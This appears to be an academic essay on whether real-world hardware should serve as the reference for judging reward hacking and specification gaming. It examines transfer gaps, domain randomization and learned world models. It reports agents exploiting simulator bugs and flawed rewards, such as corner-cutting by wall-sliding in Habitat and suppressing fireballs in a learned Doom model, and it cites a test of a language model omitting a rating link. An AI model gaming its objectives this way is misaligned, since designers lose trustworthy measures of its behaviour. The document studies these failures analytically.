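# Physical reality as the reference environment for judging AI exploits

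## The sim-to-real test and the assumption behind it

A simulator is a computer program that approximates a system, usually a physical one. Given the current state of a robot and an action, it computes the next state and what the robot's sensors would register. Engineers train robots and other agents in simulators because a program can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, without breaking any of them. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in their review of the field, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, that no simulator is perfect because friction, noise and sensor delays are too complex to compute in full.

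Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The designer writes a reward, a formula that turns what happens in the simulator into a number, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the total reward. Evolutionary methods instead breed from the candidates in a population with the best score, or "fitness". In both cases the designer influences the agent only through the score and the simulator, so a requirement the designer forgot to include in either has no effect on the result.

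In *Specification gaming*, a post on the website of the AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Other researchers use "reward hacking" to mean much the same thing. An exploit is behaviour of this kind, which scores well on the stated objective by a route the designer would reject. Designer intent covers both the outcome that the people who set the task wanted and the limits they would place on how an agent reaches it.

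In one example from the post, a simulated robot made of blocks was supposed to learn to walk, but it hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The clip comes from *AI Learns to Walk*, a 2019 video by Code Bullet. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the list of cases behind the post, attributes the slide to a quirk of the physics engine, Box2D, in which one leg clipped into the other and "phantom forces" carried the robot along. The list doesn't explain these forces further, but it does explain a similar case from 2013, in which simulated creatures sank into the floor between two time steps, before the program detected a collision. The overlap then generated a repelling force, and the creatures gained energy from nothing. The robot's overlapping legs may well have produced thrust in the same way.

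Surprise alone does not make a behaviour an exploit. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that looked to some players like an operator's mistake. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) quote David Silver of the AlphaGo team, who explains that players learn to make this kind of move on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. The move, known as Move 37, helped AlphaGo win the game and is now part of what Go players know. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with the behaviour of a simulated robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over, which raised that face without any stacking. Both behaviours were unexpected and scored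 well, but people welcome the move because they wanted AlphaGo to win by the rules, and reject the flip because the designers wanted a stack.

### The test as an inference

Roboticists have a practical check for suspicious behaviour, the sim-to-real test. They take the behaviour that an agent learned in a simulator, run it on physical hardware, and count failure there as evidence of an exploit. As a rule of inference it looks like this:

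1. The behaviour scores well in the simulator.
2. The same behaviour fails on hardware.
3. Therefore the behaviour is an exploit.

The rule depends on a premise that people seldom write down, that the physical world defines what the designer intended, so whatever fails there was never a proper solution. The leg-hooking slide makes the rule look obvious. Solid legs cannot pass into each other, so no physical copy of the figure could move that way, and many people would call the slide a cheat for that reason. But the argument's first two lines are measurements and its conclusion is about what the designer would reject, so it needs the premise to connect them.

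Without that premise, failure on hardware has other explanations. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) pairs simulated episodes with real ones for a set of robot policies. Every policy succeeded more often in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 pairs the policy succeeded only in simulation, and in 10 it succeeded only on the robot. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put a single object into a bin in nine of nine simulated episodes and in three of nine real ones. Much of the trouble with the bin tasks arose because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, and the robot easily pushed it out of place. Those failures reflect an error in the simulated mass, not an exploit by the policy.

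A behavior that works on real hardware can still be an exploit. The Lego flip breaks no law of physics, and a real arm could presumably do it on a real table. It would then pass the sim-to-real test, but the designers would still reject it.

### Where "reality gap" comes from

The reality gap is the set of differences between a simulator and the physical system it models. The phrase goes back at least to evolutionary robotics in the 1990s, when researchers used artificial evolution to develop robot controllers. This took many trials, which are slow on real robots, so the researchers needed simulators but worried about their accuracy. Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave differently. In *Noise and the reality gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested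 how far this warning held.

Their robot was the Khepera, a cylinder 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. Jakobi and colleagues built a simulation of it from measurements of the real device and evolved small neural networks for two tasks: moving around an arena without hitting anything, and driving towards a lamp. For the arena the fitness was F = V(1 − √D), where V grows with wheel speed and D with any steady bias towards turning left or right. They ran each task with no noise in the simulation, with noise at the level they had measured on the robot, and with double that level, five evolutionary runs each time. Then they loaded the evolved networks onto the real Khepera and marked, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The averages were:

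| Noise in the simulation | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking the light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double the measured level | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The exact figures mean little, because each condition had only five runs and the researchers themselves scored them by eye. Two of the networks are more instructive. One, from the noise-free arena, always turned exactly ninety degrees, so it circled the simulated room indefinitely and scored well. The real Khepera never responds in exactly the same way twice, so its turns were slightly off and it could not settle into the circuit. Because the network was "blind" on one side, the robot ran into things. Another network, which Jakobi and colleagues evolved with double noise, sought the lamp almost perfectly in simulation. When the robot faced the lamp squarely, the sensors on both sides were lit too weakly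 for both to drive the wheels at once. In the simulator, random noise occasionally pushed both signals over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

Jakobi and colleagues describe such behaviours as ones that score highly in simulation and "necessarily fail to work in reality", which is almost exactly the sim-to-real test. Yet both networks did what their tasks required in simulation. One toured a room without collisions and the other drove to a lamp. They counted as failures because the researchers had stated that "the aim of evolutionary robotics is to produce working real robots", and these networks could not drive a Khepera. That judgement relied on the researchers' own aim and needed no general principle about reality.

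### The premise in current work

Robotics today still uses this standard, often without stating its purpose. Aljalbout and colleagues formally define the reality gap as a difference between two decision problems, one simulated and one real. They distinguish it from the resulting drop in a policy's score, which is called the transfer gap when it is signed. They warn that a policy can do very well in simulation just by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases. *Physical AI* (2026) divides the reality gap into a dynamics gap, a distribution gap (training did not cover the situations the robot meets) and an objective gap (success in simulation is not real success). An example of the last is a success check that accepts a part once it reaches the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. *Physical AI* recommends auditing such checks against physical outcomes. That is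 sound advice for a factory, but it assumes that the physical outcome is the one somebody wanted.

Bora (2026) builds the premise into a definition in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. A proxy is a computable quantity that stands in for "a physical target", and it diverges when it indicates success while the target is absent. But Bora worked entirely with a simulated humanoid. In one case the humanoid had to lift a leg, and an automatic gate raised the difficulty whenever the error, averaged over joints and time, stayed below 0.25 radians. The average was 0.06 to 0.07 even though the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees and both feet stayed on the ground. The absent target was the leg lift Bora had intended from the start, and Bora could establish its absence from simulated joint angles and contact forces, without any hardware.

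In other work, the reference environment, meaning the one people use as the standard for judging behaviour from another environment, is itself a program. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies inside neural networks that imitate a four-legged robot, then tested them in a hand-built model in the physics engine MuJoCo. There, policies from every simulator that Singh trained from scratch fell over or stood still. Singh states that the study used no physical robot. Dharna and colleagues describe an older case, from Ha and Schmidhuber, in which an agent practised the video game Doom inside a learned model of it and found a way of moving that kept the monsters from ever firing. Ha and Schmidhuber wrote that such a policy would fail in "the actual environment", meaning the game.

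For language models, exploits can be defined without a second environment. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as a hack if a model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation function. In one of the tests, which has no hardware counterpart where the exploit could fail, a model plays a customer-service agent who must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The test measures how much more often the model leaves out the link for a belligerent customer than for a friendly one.

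### Simulator bugs in the DeepMind post

Krakovna and colleagues argue that their leg-hooking example is relevant to agents in the real world, though they acknowledge that such cases may at first seem amusing but irrelevant because the real world has no simulator bugs. They attribute the problem to "a failure of abstraction" rather than to the bug itself: the designer of the walking task held a false belief about the simulator's physics, and the agent's behaviour depended on the difference between that belief and the facts. They give a parallel example outside any simulator. Someone who sets an agent to optimise road traffic may assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a clever enough agent could discover otherwise. Such assumptions usually go unstated because they concern details that never occurred to the designer, and Krakovna and colleagues expect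 more of them as tasks grow too complex to think through.

This answer moves the fault. On the usual account of the sliding robot, the simulator is wrong about the world. On theirs the designer is wrong about the environment, whichever environment that is, and a designer can be wrong about a city as easily as about Box2D. The argument gives the physical world no exemption, and it already contains the thought that hardware and places can have something like bugs of their own. (The post treats separately the case where an agent alters the reward itself, which it calls reward tampering.)

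The sim-to-real test also doesn't show how to tell a good surprise from a bad one. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the Lego flip at opposite ends of a spectrum and concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Their spectrum runs from incorrect to correct specifications and doesn't consider physical realism. Counting failures on a robot is objective, but it wouldn't separate these two cases, because the flip would pass and Move 37 involves no hardware to test.

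Later practice supports the concession. The list of examples includes an agent that made a key reappear in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* through what looked like a flaw in the emulator, but a note says this may be an intentional feature of the game. If so, whether the agent exploited a flaw depends on what the game's makers intended, which running the game more would not reveal. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work by AI agents, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent carried out the action and the commands themselves show its purpose. Language models read every run, and the benchmark's makers checked each finding by hand. They still left out eleven borderline cases, such as an agent that took development measurements through an edited copy of a checker, and recorded ambiguous specification gaming separately.

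### Three meanings of "privileged"

People who give reality a privileged place in these judgements may be claiming any of three different things.

One claim is that a trial in the physical world is the best evidence of how a behaviour will perform. A simulator leaves out any effect that nobody modelled, but hardware is still subject to it. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of motor torque, which depends on battery voltage. The voltage sags under load, and simulators rarely include this, so a policy can demand a torque that the real motor cannot deliver. The claim is strong where the behaviour will run on similar hardware in similar conditions, and weaker where the conditions of use differ from those of the trial. Some engineers write these conditions down as an operational envelope.

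Another claim is that failures have worse consequences in reality than in simulation. A simulated robot can fall without causing damage, but Aljalbout and colleagues point out that a policy that fails to transfer can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby. This is a good reason for caution before a release, whatever one thinks about exploits.

The remaining claim is that success or failure in the physical world settles what the designer meant. The sim-to-real test needs this claim, and it is the one in dispute. The claims about evidence and consequences can both hold without it. Suppose a laboratory runs the Lego flip on a real arm. The trial is excellent evidence that the arm will flip the block again tomorrow, and any damage the flip does is to real equipment. But the trial doesn't show whether the designers wanted a stack. They did, but finding that out requires asking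 them or reading the task description.

The claim about intent gets much of its appeal from cases like the Khepera, where the designers wanted a working machine, so a failure on hardware meant they did not get what they wanted. The physical world is the standard in such cases because of the designers' purpose, and a different purpose would have made another environment the standard. Defending the claim in general means holding that the physical world is still the standard when designers never thought of hardware, or meant the result for a game or a computer system. The leg-hooking walker is hard to explain on that view. It was a figure in a video, and its slide was already an exploit on the screen because its maker had asked for walking.

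## What a transfer result measures

A trial on a robot ends in a score, such as the robot's speed or the share of attempts that succeeded. Write J(π; E) for the average score of a policy π in an environment E. The transfer gap is the policy's score in the environment where it trained minus its score in the reference environment:

gap(π) = J(π; training environment) − J(π; reference environment)

A walker that reaches 2.0 m/s in a simulator and 0.5 m/s on the robot has a gap of 1.5 m/s. The gap is near zero when the policy scores about the same in both environments, and negative when it scores higher in the reference environment than in training. The designer's intent affects the gap only through the score.

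### The test step by step

Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, treat the simulator and the real world as two decision problems with the same states, actions, reward and starting point. They differ only in the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. The paper assumes that the probabilities the two functions give to any event differ by at most a fixed amount, ε_sim. Since the same policy runs in both, any gap in its results can only come from the transition function.

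Actual trials hold fewer things constant. Wagenmaker and colleagues mention that a real robot may also perceive its surroundings differently from a simulated one. The scoring can differ too. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) computed rewards from the exact simulated state when they compared simulators, but from sensor readings when they ran the same policies on hardware. Sensor errors would then appear as part of the gap between simulation and reality.

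The next step is to run the policy in the reference environment, usually only a few times because hardware is slow. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to push a puck with a robot arm, and it failed in all six real trials. (Their own method, which uses the simulator to learn how to explore and then learns the task from real data, succeeded in all six.) Six trials are too few to measure how poor the policy is, since one that worked three times in ten would still fail six times in a row about 12% of the time.

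The formula measures the gap but doesn't set a cut-off for what counts as an exploit, so the tester must choose one. Muratore and colleagues drew a line on their plots at roughly the score where a task counts as solved. That is a reasonable choice, but it measures success at the task, and a policy can fall below the line for many reasons other than an exploit.

### Why training leaves a gap without any bug

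One reason is that training itself produces a gap between simulated and real performance, even when the simulator has no major fault. Muratore and colleagues call this simulation optimization bias.

A simulator has parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients and time delays, and engineers know the true values only roughly. Let ξ stand for one setting of all the parameters, drawn from a distribution that covers the plausible values. The engineers want a policy θ with a high average score over the whole distribution, J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]. They can't compute that average, so they draw n settings and train on the sample average Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

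b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

where each maximum is over all policies. The left-hand term is the best score that training can reach on its n simulators, averaged over all the samples of n that the engineers might have drawn. The right-hand term is the best score that any single policy could achieve over the whole distribution.

The bias is never negative. On any sample, the winner of the training run scores at least as well as the policy that is best over the whole distribution, because the winner has the highest score on that sample. Over many samples, the best policy's average score equals its true score, so the winners' average can't be lower than that. Muratore and colleagues make the same argument using Jensen's inequality.

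In an invented example, two gaits, A and B, both average 1.0 m/s over all plausible simulators. In half of the simulators the floor grips a little too well, and A scores 1.2 and B 0.8. In the other half it grips too little, and the scores are reversed. Engineers who train in one simulator always choose a gait that scores 1.2, which overestimates its average speed by 0.2 m/s. If they train across two simulators drawn at random, the errors agree half the time and the chosen gait scores 1.2. Otherwise the errors cancel and both gaits score 1.0. The expected score is therefore 1.1, and the bias falls to 0.1 m/s. No simulator here has a bug, and the errors average out to zero. The overestimate arises because the engineers choose whichever gait the errors favor.

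The bias is closely related to the transfer gap. Suppose that training finds the best policy for its sample, and that the reference environment is the whole distribution. The average gap then splits exactly into two parts:

average gap = b + average optimality gap

The optimality gap is how far the trained policy's true score falls short of the best possible true score. Neither part can be negative, so the average gap can't be either. A particular robot may still do better than its simulator by luck.

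Muratore and colleagues couldn't compute the bias directly, since that requires the true optimum. Instead, their algorithm trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then trains other policies on fresh sets, starting from the candidate. It measures how much better these policies perform than the candidate on the simulators they were trained on, and computes an upper confidence bound on the difference. If the bound is too high, the algorithm starts again with more simulators. The procedure needs no data from the robot.

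Muratore and colleagues tested policies on a plate that must keep a ball centred and a cart that must keep a pole upright. Policies trained only on the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all ten with the pole. Policies trained in randomized simulators mostly transferred. The researchers suspect that a wrong friction value caused the ball policy to fail, and they attribute the larger gap between simulation and hardware on the cart to effects such as wear on a plastic gear. These modelling errors are much more ordinary than the phantom forces behind the leg-hooking robot.

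The paper acknowledges that its method assumes the target lies within the distribution of simulators, which nobody can guarantee for a real machine.

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, discuss the bias alongside other measures of transfer. One alternative, from Kadian and colleagues, is the correlation between simulated and real scores across many policies. A value near one predicts good transfer, while they read a value near zero as a sign that the agent exploited the simulator. Unlike the bias estimate, this measure needs real trials, but those trials can reveal an effect that no simulator in the distribution includes.

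Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, analyse a related gap. They measure how far an agent's actions fall short of the best available ones, both in deployment and over the training episodes, and split the difference between these two shortfalls into an extrinsic part, caused by the change of environment, and an intrinsic part, caused by learning from a limited number of episodes. The intrinsic part would remain if the two environments were identical, so the training score in the gap formula should come from fresh episodes in the training environment, not from the training log. Their upper bound on the extrinsic part grows with the square of the number of steps in an episode, so a small error at each step can add up in a long task. Their experiments on two small grid-world tasks agreed with the theory.

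### Three walkers with the same simulated speed

Consider three invented policies for a legged robot whose designers asked for a fast walk. All of them reach 2.0 m/s in the simulator.

The contact-bug walker pushes a foot slightly into the floor, and an error in the collision code throws it forward. The strong-motor walker has an ordinary gait, but it needs more torque than the real motors can deliver. The back-slider lies down and pushes itself along on its smooth back, which also works on a real floor.

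| Policy | Simulator (m/s) | Robot (m/s) | Transfer gap (m/s) | Would the designers reject the method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact-bug walker | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Strong-motor walker | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | No, though it is too slow to use |
| Back-slider | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | Yes |

With any cut-off between 0.1 and 1.6 m/s, the sim-to-real test labels the contact-bug walker and the strong-motor walker as exploits and clears the back-slider. It is wrong about the strong-motor walker and the back-slider. A cut-off of 1.7 m/s would separate the two walkers, but only because of the numbers in this example. With slightly weaker motors, the strong-motor walker would not move at all and would have the largest gap in the table.

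The designers would respond differently to each policy. Where the simulator has the wrong motor strength, they could correct it or buy better motors, and keep the gait. For the contact-bug walker, they would have to repair the collision code, because better hardware wouldn't make the gait work. For the back-slider, they would have to change the reward, because the simulator and the robot are both working correctly. To choose among these repairs, the designers need to know how each policy moves, which they could learn from a video but not from the gap.

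The correlation measure doesn't help either. All three policies have the same simulated score, so there is no variation to correlate with the real speeds.

### Software as the reference environment

The reference environment in the gap formula doesn't have to be physical. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) reports scores for its Doom experiment from both the learned model and the game. In the scenario used, the player has to survive fireballs shot by monsters across a room. An agent scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100, and the scenario counts as solved when the average score over 100 attempts is above 750.

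Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 attempts by a random policy. They trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the prediction network instead of the game, and afterwards ran it in the actual game.

In early experiments, the controller's movements kept the monsters from firing, but only in some attempts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could move in a way that made it disappear, which can't happen in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the learned model is only approximate, and that the controller also had access to the model's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

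They raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters each prediction, to make such tricks harder. The scores below are averages, with the spread in brackets, and the last column is the difference between the averages.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the game | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 (±140) | 193 (±58) | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 (±277) | 196 (±50) | 1,864 |
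| 1.00 | 1,145 (±690) | 868 (±511) | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 (±546) | 1,092 (±556) | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 (±269) | 753 (±139) | −21 |

A policy that acted at random scored 210 in the game, so the controllers from the two lowest temperatures had learned nothing useful. The largest gap in the table is at a temperature of 0.10, where the model is almost deterministic and its monsters never fire, whatever the controller does. Nearly any policy would get close to the maximum score there, so the gap doesn't come from the trick with the fireballs. The controller depended on the absence of fireballs but did nothing to cause it. Ha and Schmidhuber report no separate score for the movements that did suppress fireballs.

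At a temperature of 1.15, the gap is negative because the controller did better in the original game than in the learned model. The model was harder than the game, with fireballs that moved less predictably and occasional deaths for no visible reason.

The game plays the role that hardware does in a robotics experiment, and Ha and Schmidhuber at one point refer to its "harsh reality".

### Reality as one more variation

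The more successful policies of Muratore and colleagues were trained with domain randomization. Designers who use this method vary the simulator widely during training and hope that reality falls within the range, rather than trying to make one simulator match reality. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that with enough variability, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

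Tobin and colleagues tested vision rather than control, training neural networks to locate simple objects, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. The training images were deliberately unrealistic, with random colours and checker patterns on every surface, random lights, a slightly moved camera and up to ten irrelevant objects. On 480 webcam photographs, the networks' average error was about 1.5 cm, accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects in clutter. On simulated images it was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, a difference that Tobin and colleagues describe as overfitting to the simulated data. Real photographs were still harder for these networks than another simulated variation would have been.

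The 2021 review quotes a stronger version of this idea from 1997. Jakobi, whose work with the Khepera robot appeared in 1995, claimed that a simulation's inaccuracy does not matter as long as controllers evolve to be reliably fit in it.

Domain randomization maximizes E[J(θ, ξ)], the average over all variations, so the real world counts only as much as its own parameter setting does, which is very little. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states the assumption the method needs, that the real world's parameters have a probability above zero under the randomized distribution. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) extends the approach to learned simulators like the Doom model by creating many versions of the model, in the hope that a policy that works in all of them will work in the true environment.

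On this view, a policy that scores well in a thousand simulators and badly on the robot has failed in one environment out of a thousand and one. This transfer gap would suggest that the designers chose too narrow a range of simulators, and it would be odd to call the policy a cheat because of it.

The view also suggests a way to find exploits without hardware, since a policy that depends on one simulator's peculiarities should do badly in others. This method would only partly work on the three walkers. If the designers randomized motor strength, training would push the strong-motor walker towards a gait that weaker motors can manage. The method would miss the contact-bug walker if every variation used the same collision code, which is likely when designers vary only masses and friction. To catch it, they would need to change the physics engine as well. Muratore and colleagues note in their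 2021 review that friction and contact models differ considerably between engines, and that the differences showed when researchers moved a policy between engines. The back-slider would presumably slide in every variation, so the method would miss it too.

Wagenmaker and colleagues object that changing a simulator's parameters cannot remove some of its differences from reality. They assume such a mismatch and expect randomization to fail there. For example, a rigid-body simulator with random masses still has no parts that bend.

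Tobin and colleagues treated reality as one variation during training, but they measured success on photographs of a real table. According to *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, designers can't know in advance which randomization will work, so they generally tune it based on real-world performance. Reality is then the reference environment again, because these designers, like the Khepera's, want a robot that works.

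### Learned world models since 2025

Recent work on robots uses the set-up of the Doom experiment on a larger scale. The learned simulator, which researchers call a world model, often predicts the result of each action as video.

The main difficulty is that training changes the policy, which then reaches situations the world model has rarely seen. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), errors compound along the trajectories the policy chooses, and a fixed simulator fails most often on the states a changed policy visits. One system the survey covers, World-VLA-Loop, therefore feeds the updated policy's attempts back into the world model. *PlayWorld* (2026) adds that in tasks with a lot of physical contact, even small errors can quickly lead to impossible predictions and unstable training.

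*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) describes a robot that had to pick up a cup and empty it into a bin. The policy's actions succeeded in the world model, but the same actions failed to pick up the cup in the reference environment, a conventional simulator. The policy need not have searched for a loophole. The world model predicted success for actions that should have failed, and training on such predictions rewards the wrong actions. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes the same problem, citing earlier work, and during training it reduces the influence of predictions that look unreliable.

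Other results are more favourable. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, warns that policies may exploit artifacts of the world model, but also reports that World-Gymnast, which trains policies in a video world model, improved manipulation policies more than training in a conventional simulator did. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, used a world model only to test policies. It had trouble simulating realistic contact between objects but preserved the ranking of the policies.

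That combination is possible because a ranking depends on differences between the policies' gaps. If every policy loses 30 percentage points between the model and the robot, the best policy in the model is still the best on the robot, even though the gap is large. The ranking can change when some policies lose much more than others, as the three walkers do. So checking whether a model preserves rankings, as *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* recommends, is a different test from measuring a single policy's gap.

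*Physical AI* says that policies trained in imagination should be evaluated through "real or held-out interaction." This wording implies that the reference environment could be software, but the survey also cautions that results from games don't capture the constraints of real robots.

### What a gap establishes

A policy can fail in the reference environment without any gap. *GreenWAM* (2026), which presents a robot system that predicts the outcome of its actions as it chooses them, reviews 20 randomly drawn failures in uncluttered scenes. In 19 of them, the system had correctly predicted the failure, such as a block that the gripper never released. Counting failures alone would group these cases with the Doom controllers, so the sim-to-real test also requires a high score in training.

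The choice of reference can also reverse a result. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) studies the design of genetic circuits, where a simulator that needs little compute picks designs and fuller simulators then score them. Flynn's measure, fidelity regret, is a fuller simulator's score for the best available design minus its score for the design that was picked. This is the optimality gap with a fuller simulator in place of the true average. Flynn scales it so that 0 means the best design was picked and 1 means the worst was.

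In one comparison, whether further optimization made the designs worse depended on which reference Flynn used. Language models proposed designs, the low-compute simulator selected among them, and Flynn scored the same selections against two references. As optimization increased, regret rose from 0.558 to 0.674 against the reference that estimated the burden a circuit puts on its cell's growth. It fell from 0.313 to 0.199 against the reference that measured how clearly the circuit's "on" and "off" states differ.

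Flynn points out that the two references score different physical properties, so part of the regret comes from changing the objective rather than from modeling the same objective better. Wagenmaker and colleagues keep the reward fixed, and by that standard this is not a clean transfer test. Both references are also software that combines laboratory measurements of single gates. Flynn did not test whole circuits in the laboratory.

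If both environments use the same scoring rule and there are enough trials to rule out chance, a positive gap shows that the behaviour's score depends on something in the training environment that the reference environment lacks. For the contact-bug walker this is the faulty collision code, for the strong-motor walker it is extra torque, and for the Doom controller at the lowest temperature it is a room where nobody shoots. The gap alone isn't enough to identify this feature, but engineers can look for it by changing one feature of the simulator at a time. If they cut the simulated motors to their real strength and the strong-motor walker slows from 2.0 m/s to about 0.4, they have found the cause and can then decide whether to change the motors, the simulator or the gait.

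## The case for reality as the standard

The most direct argument for treating reality as the standard is that people build simulators to represent the physical world, so where the two disagree, the simulator is wrong. A behaviour that works only because of the disagreement depends on a mistake, and the score it earns shouldn't count. Engineers already treat such disagreements as errors in the simulator. When they find that a simulated walker depends on faulty collision code, they fix the code.

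### Wall-sliding in Habitat

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) examined a disagreement of this kind in Habitat, a simulator in which agents move through 3D scans of real buildings. An agent is given the position of a goal and must travel to it. It can turn, move forward 25 cm or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal. A second measure, SPL (success weighted by path length), also rewards short routes.

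The researchers trained nine agents in Habitat, with different sensors and training settings. They set up a 6.5 by 10 metre room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts, scanned each layout, and loaded the scans into Habitat as replicas. Each agent drove five routes per layout, three times each, both in the replica and on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. That made 405 runs in each environment, and the robot runs took 40.5 hours.

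The replica at first used settings close to those of a 2019 competition held entirely in Habitat. Nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The researchers traced part of the problem to how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that drove into an obstacle slid along it instead of stopping, and the program measured the move as a straight line from start to end, even if that line passed outside the room. The agents learned to use this to cut corners, and some of their routes counted as shorter than the shortest possible one. These shortcuts failed on the LoCoBot because its bump sensors stop it on contact. *Out of the Box* (2021) describes the same problem in a separate project, where robots got stuck trying to slide as their simulated versions had.

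Kadian and colleagues then searched for test settings that would better predict the robot's scores. They tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of random error in the agent's movements, and compared the simulated results with the robot's. The best setting had no sliding and no movement error.

| Test settings in Habitat | Correlation with the robot, success | Correlation with the robot, SPL | Pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL (of 36) |
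|---|---|---|---|
| Competition settings | 0.18 | 0.603 | 9 |
| After tuning | 0.844 | 0.875 | 5 |

The tuned figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the settings and scored them using the same robot runs. Nine agents in one room are also a small sample for a correlation. But turning off the sliding removed a known fault, so at least part of the improvement should carry over to other rooms.

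The case seems to support the argument, but its details complicate the word "mistake". Habitat's sliding was a design choice rather than a failed attempt to model a collision. Many simulators and game engines let characters slide along walls because it makes them easier for people to steer. The LoCoBot stops on contact partly because of a safety precaution built into it, and another robot might scrape along the wall and continue. No robot, however, could follow the straight line through the wall. Sliding was an error because the researchers wanted to predict how a LoCoBot would move.

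Kadian and colleagues say that a simulator need not be a perfect replica to be useful, and that its ability to predict matters more than its realism. Their simulator, for example, predicted best when it included no movement error, even though real robots never move exactly as commanded. The researchers suspect that their model of the error didn't match the conditions in the room.

The argument also shows more about the simulator than about the agents. Kadian and colleagues write that sliding policies "fail disastrously in the real world", but their averages are less clear-cut. Of the three agents that saw only colour images, the one that had the chance to learn the trick by training with sliding scored highest on the robot, with an SPL of 0.61. The two trained without sliding scored 0.33 and 0.44, but they had also trained with movement error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect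 of sliding. The researchers could tell from the disagreement between Habitat and the room that Habitat needed correcting, but they would have to watch the agents drive to find out which ones relied on sliding.

### How well simulators predict robots now

Simulated tests have since become a common way to compare robot policies. Recent studies mostly find that a good simulator ranks policies correctly but gets their success rates wrong.

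Some of these studies use RoboArena, a ranking of robot policies from physical trials at several institutions. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced the physical trials with a learned simulator, and its results for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with the real ranking. The match improved with more simulated trials. *RoboLab* (2026) ranked four policies in the same order as RoboArena, though the correlation between the scores was only 0.68.

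Simulation can overstate or understate real success rates. *SO-101 Bench* found that policies did better in simulation than in reality, but that comparisons between them still transferred. In *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilt real scenes in simulation, simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in all but one case, and the order of the three policies was correct on both tasks. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports larger differences. One policy stacked dishes in every real trial but in 34% of simulated ones. Another succeeded every time on the robot and 64% of the time in simulation. A third succeeded 40% of the time on the robot and never in simulation, so the order was still right.

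Some simulators do worse outside their makers' own tests. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports a strong correlation between real and simulated results in six scenes at two institutions. But when the *SimFoundry* team ran policies in PolaRiS, most did poorly, especially on tasks they had received extra training for on real robots. This is one team's test of a rival simulator, so it needs independent confirmation.

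Correlation can also mislead when the policies perform similarly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the usual correlation coefficient becomes unstable in that case, and recommends also using a measure that penalises a wrong order more when the real difference is large. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation ranked two policies correctly in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, one policy succeeded 40% of the time on the robot and 37.5% in simulation, while the other succeeded 35% of the time on the robot and 73.75% in simulation. A five-point difference on a robot could easily be chance, so the simulated order may be right, but 73.75% is clearly too high for a policy that succeeded 35% of the time on the robot.

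These results make it hard to treat every mismatch as the simulator's error, because what counts as an error depends on what the simulator is for. A simulator that predicts a 34% success rate for a policy that never fails on the robot is useless for estimating how often the policy will work in a kitchen, but it may be good enough for choosing between two policies.

### Hide-and-seek

The argument from representation applies only where a simulator is meant to stand for something real. A different argument starts from cases like the leg-hooking walker, where nobody plans to build hardware but people still judge the behavior by real physics. If they are right to do so, physics is the standard regardless of the designer's plans.

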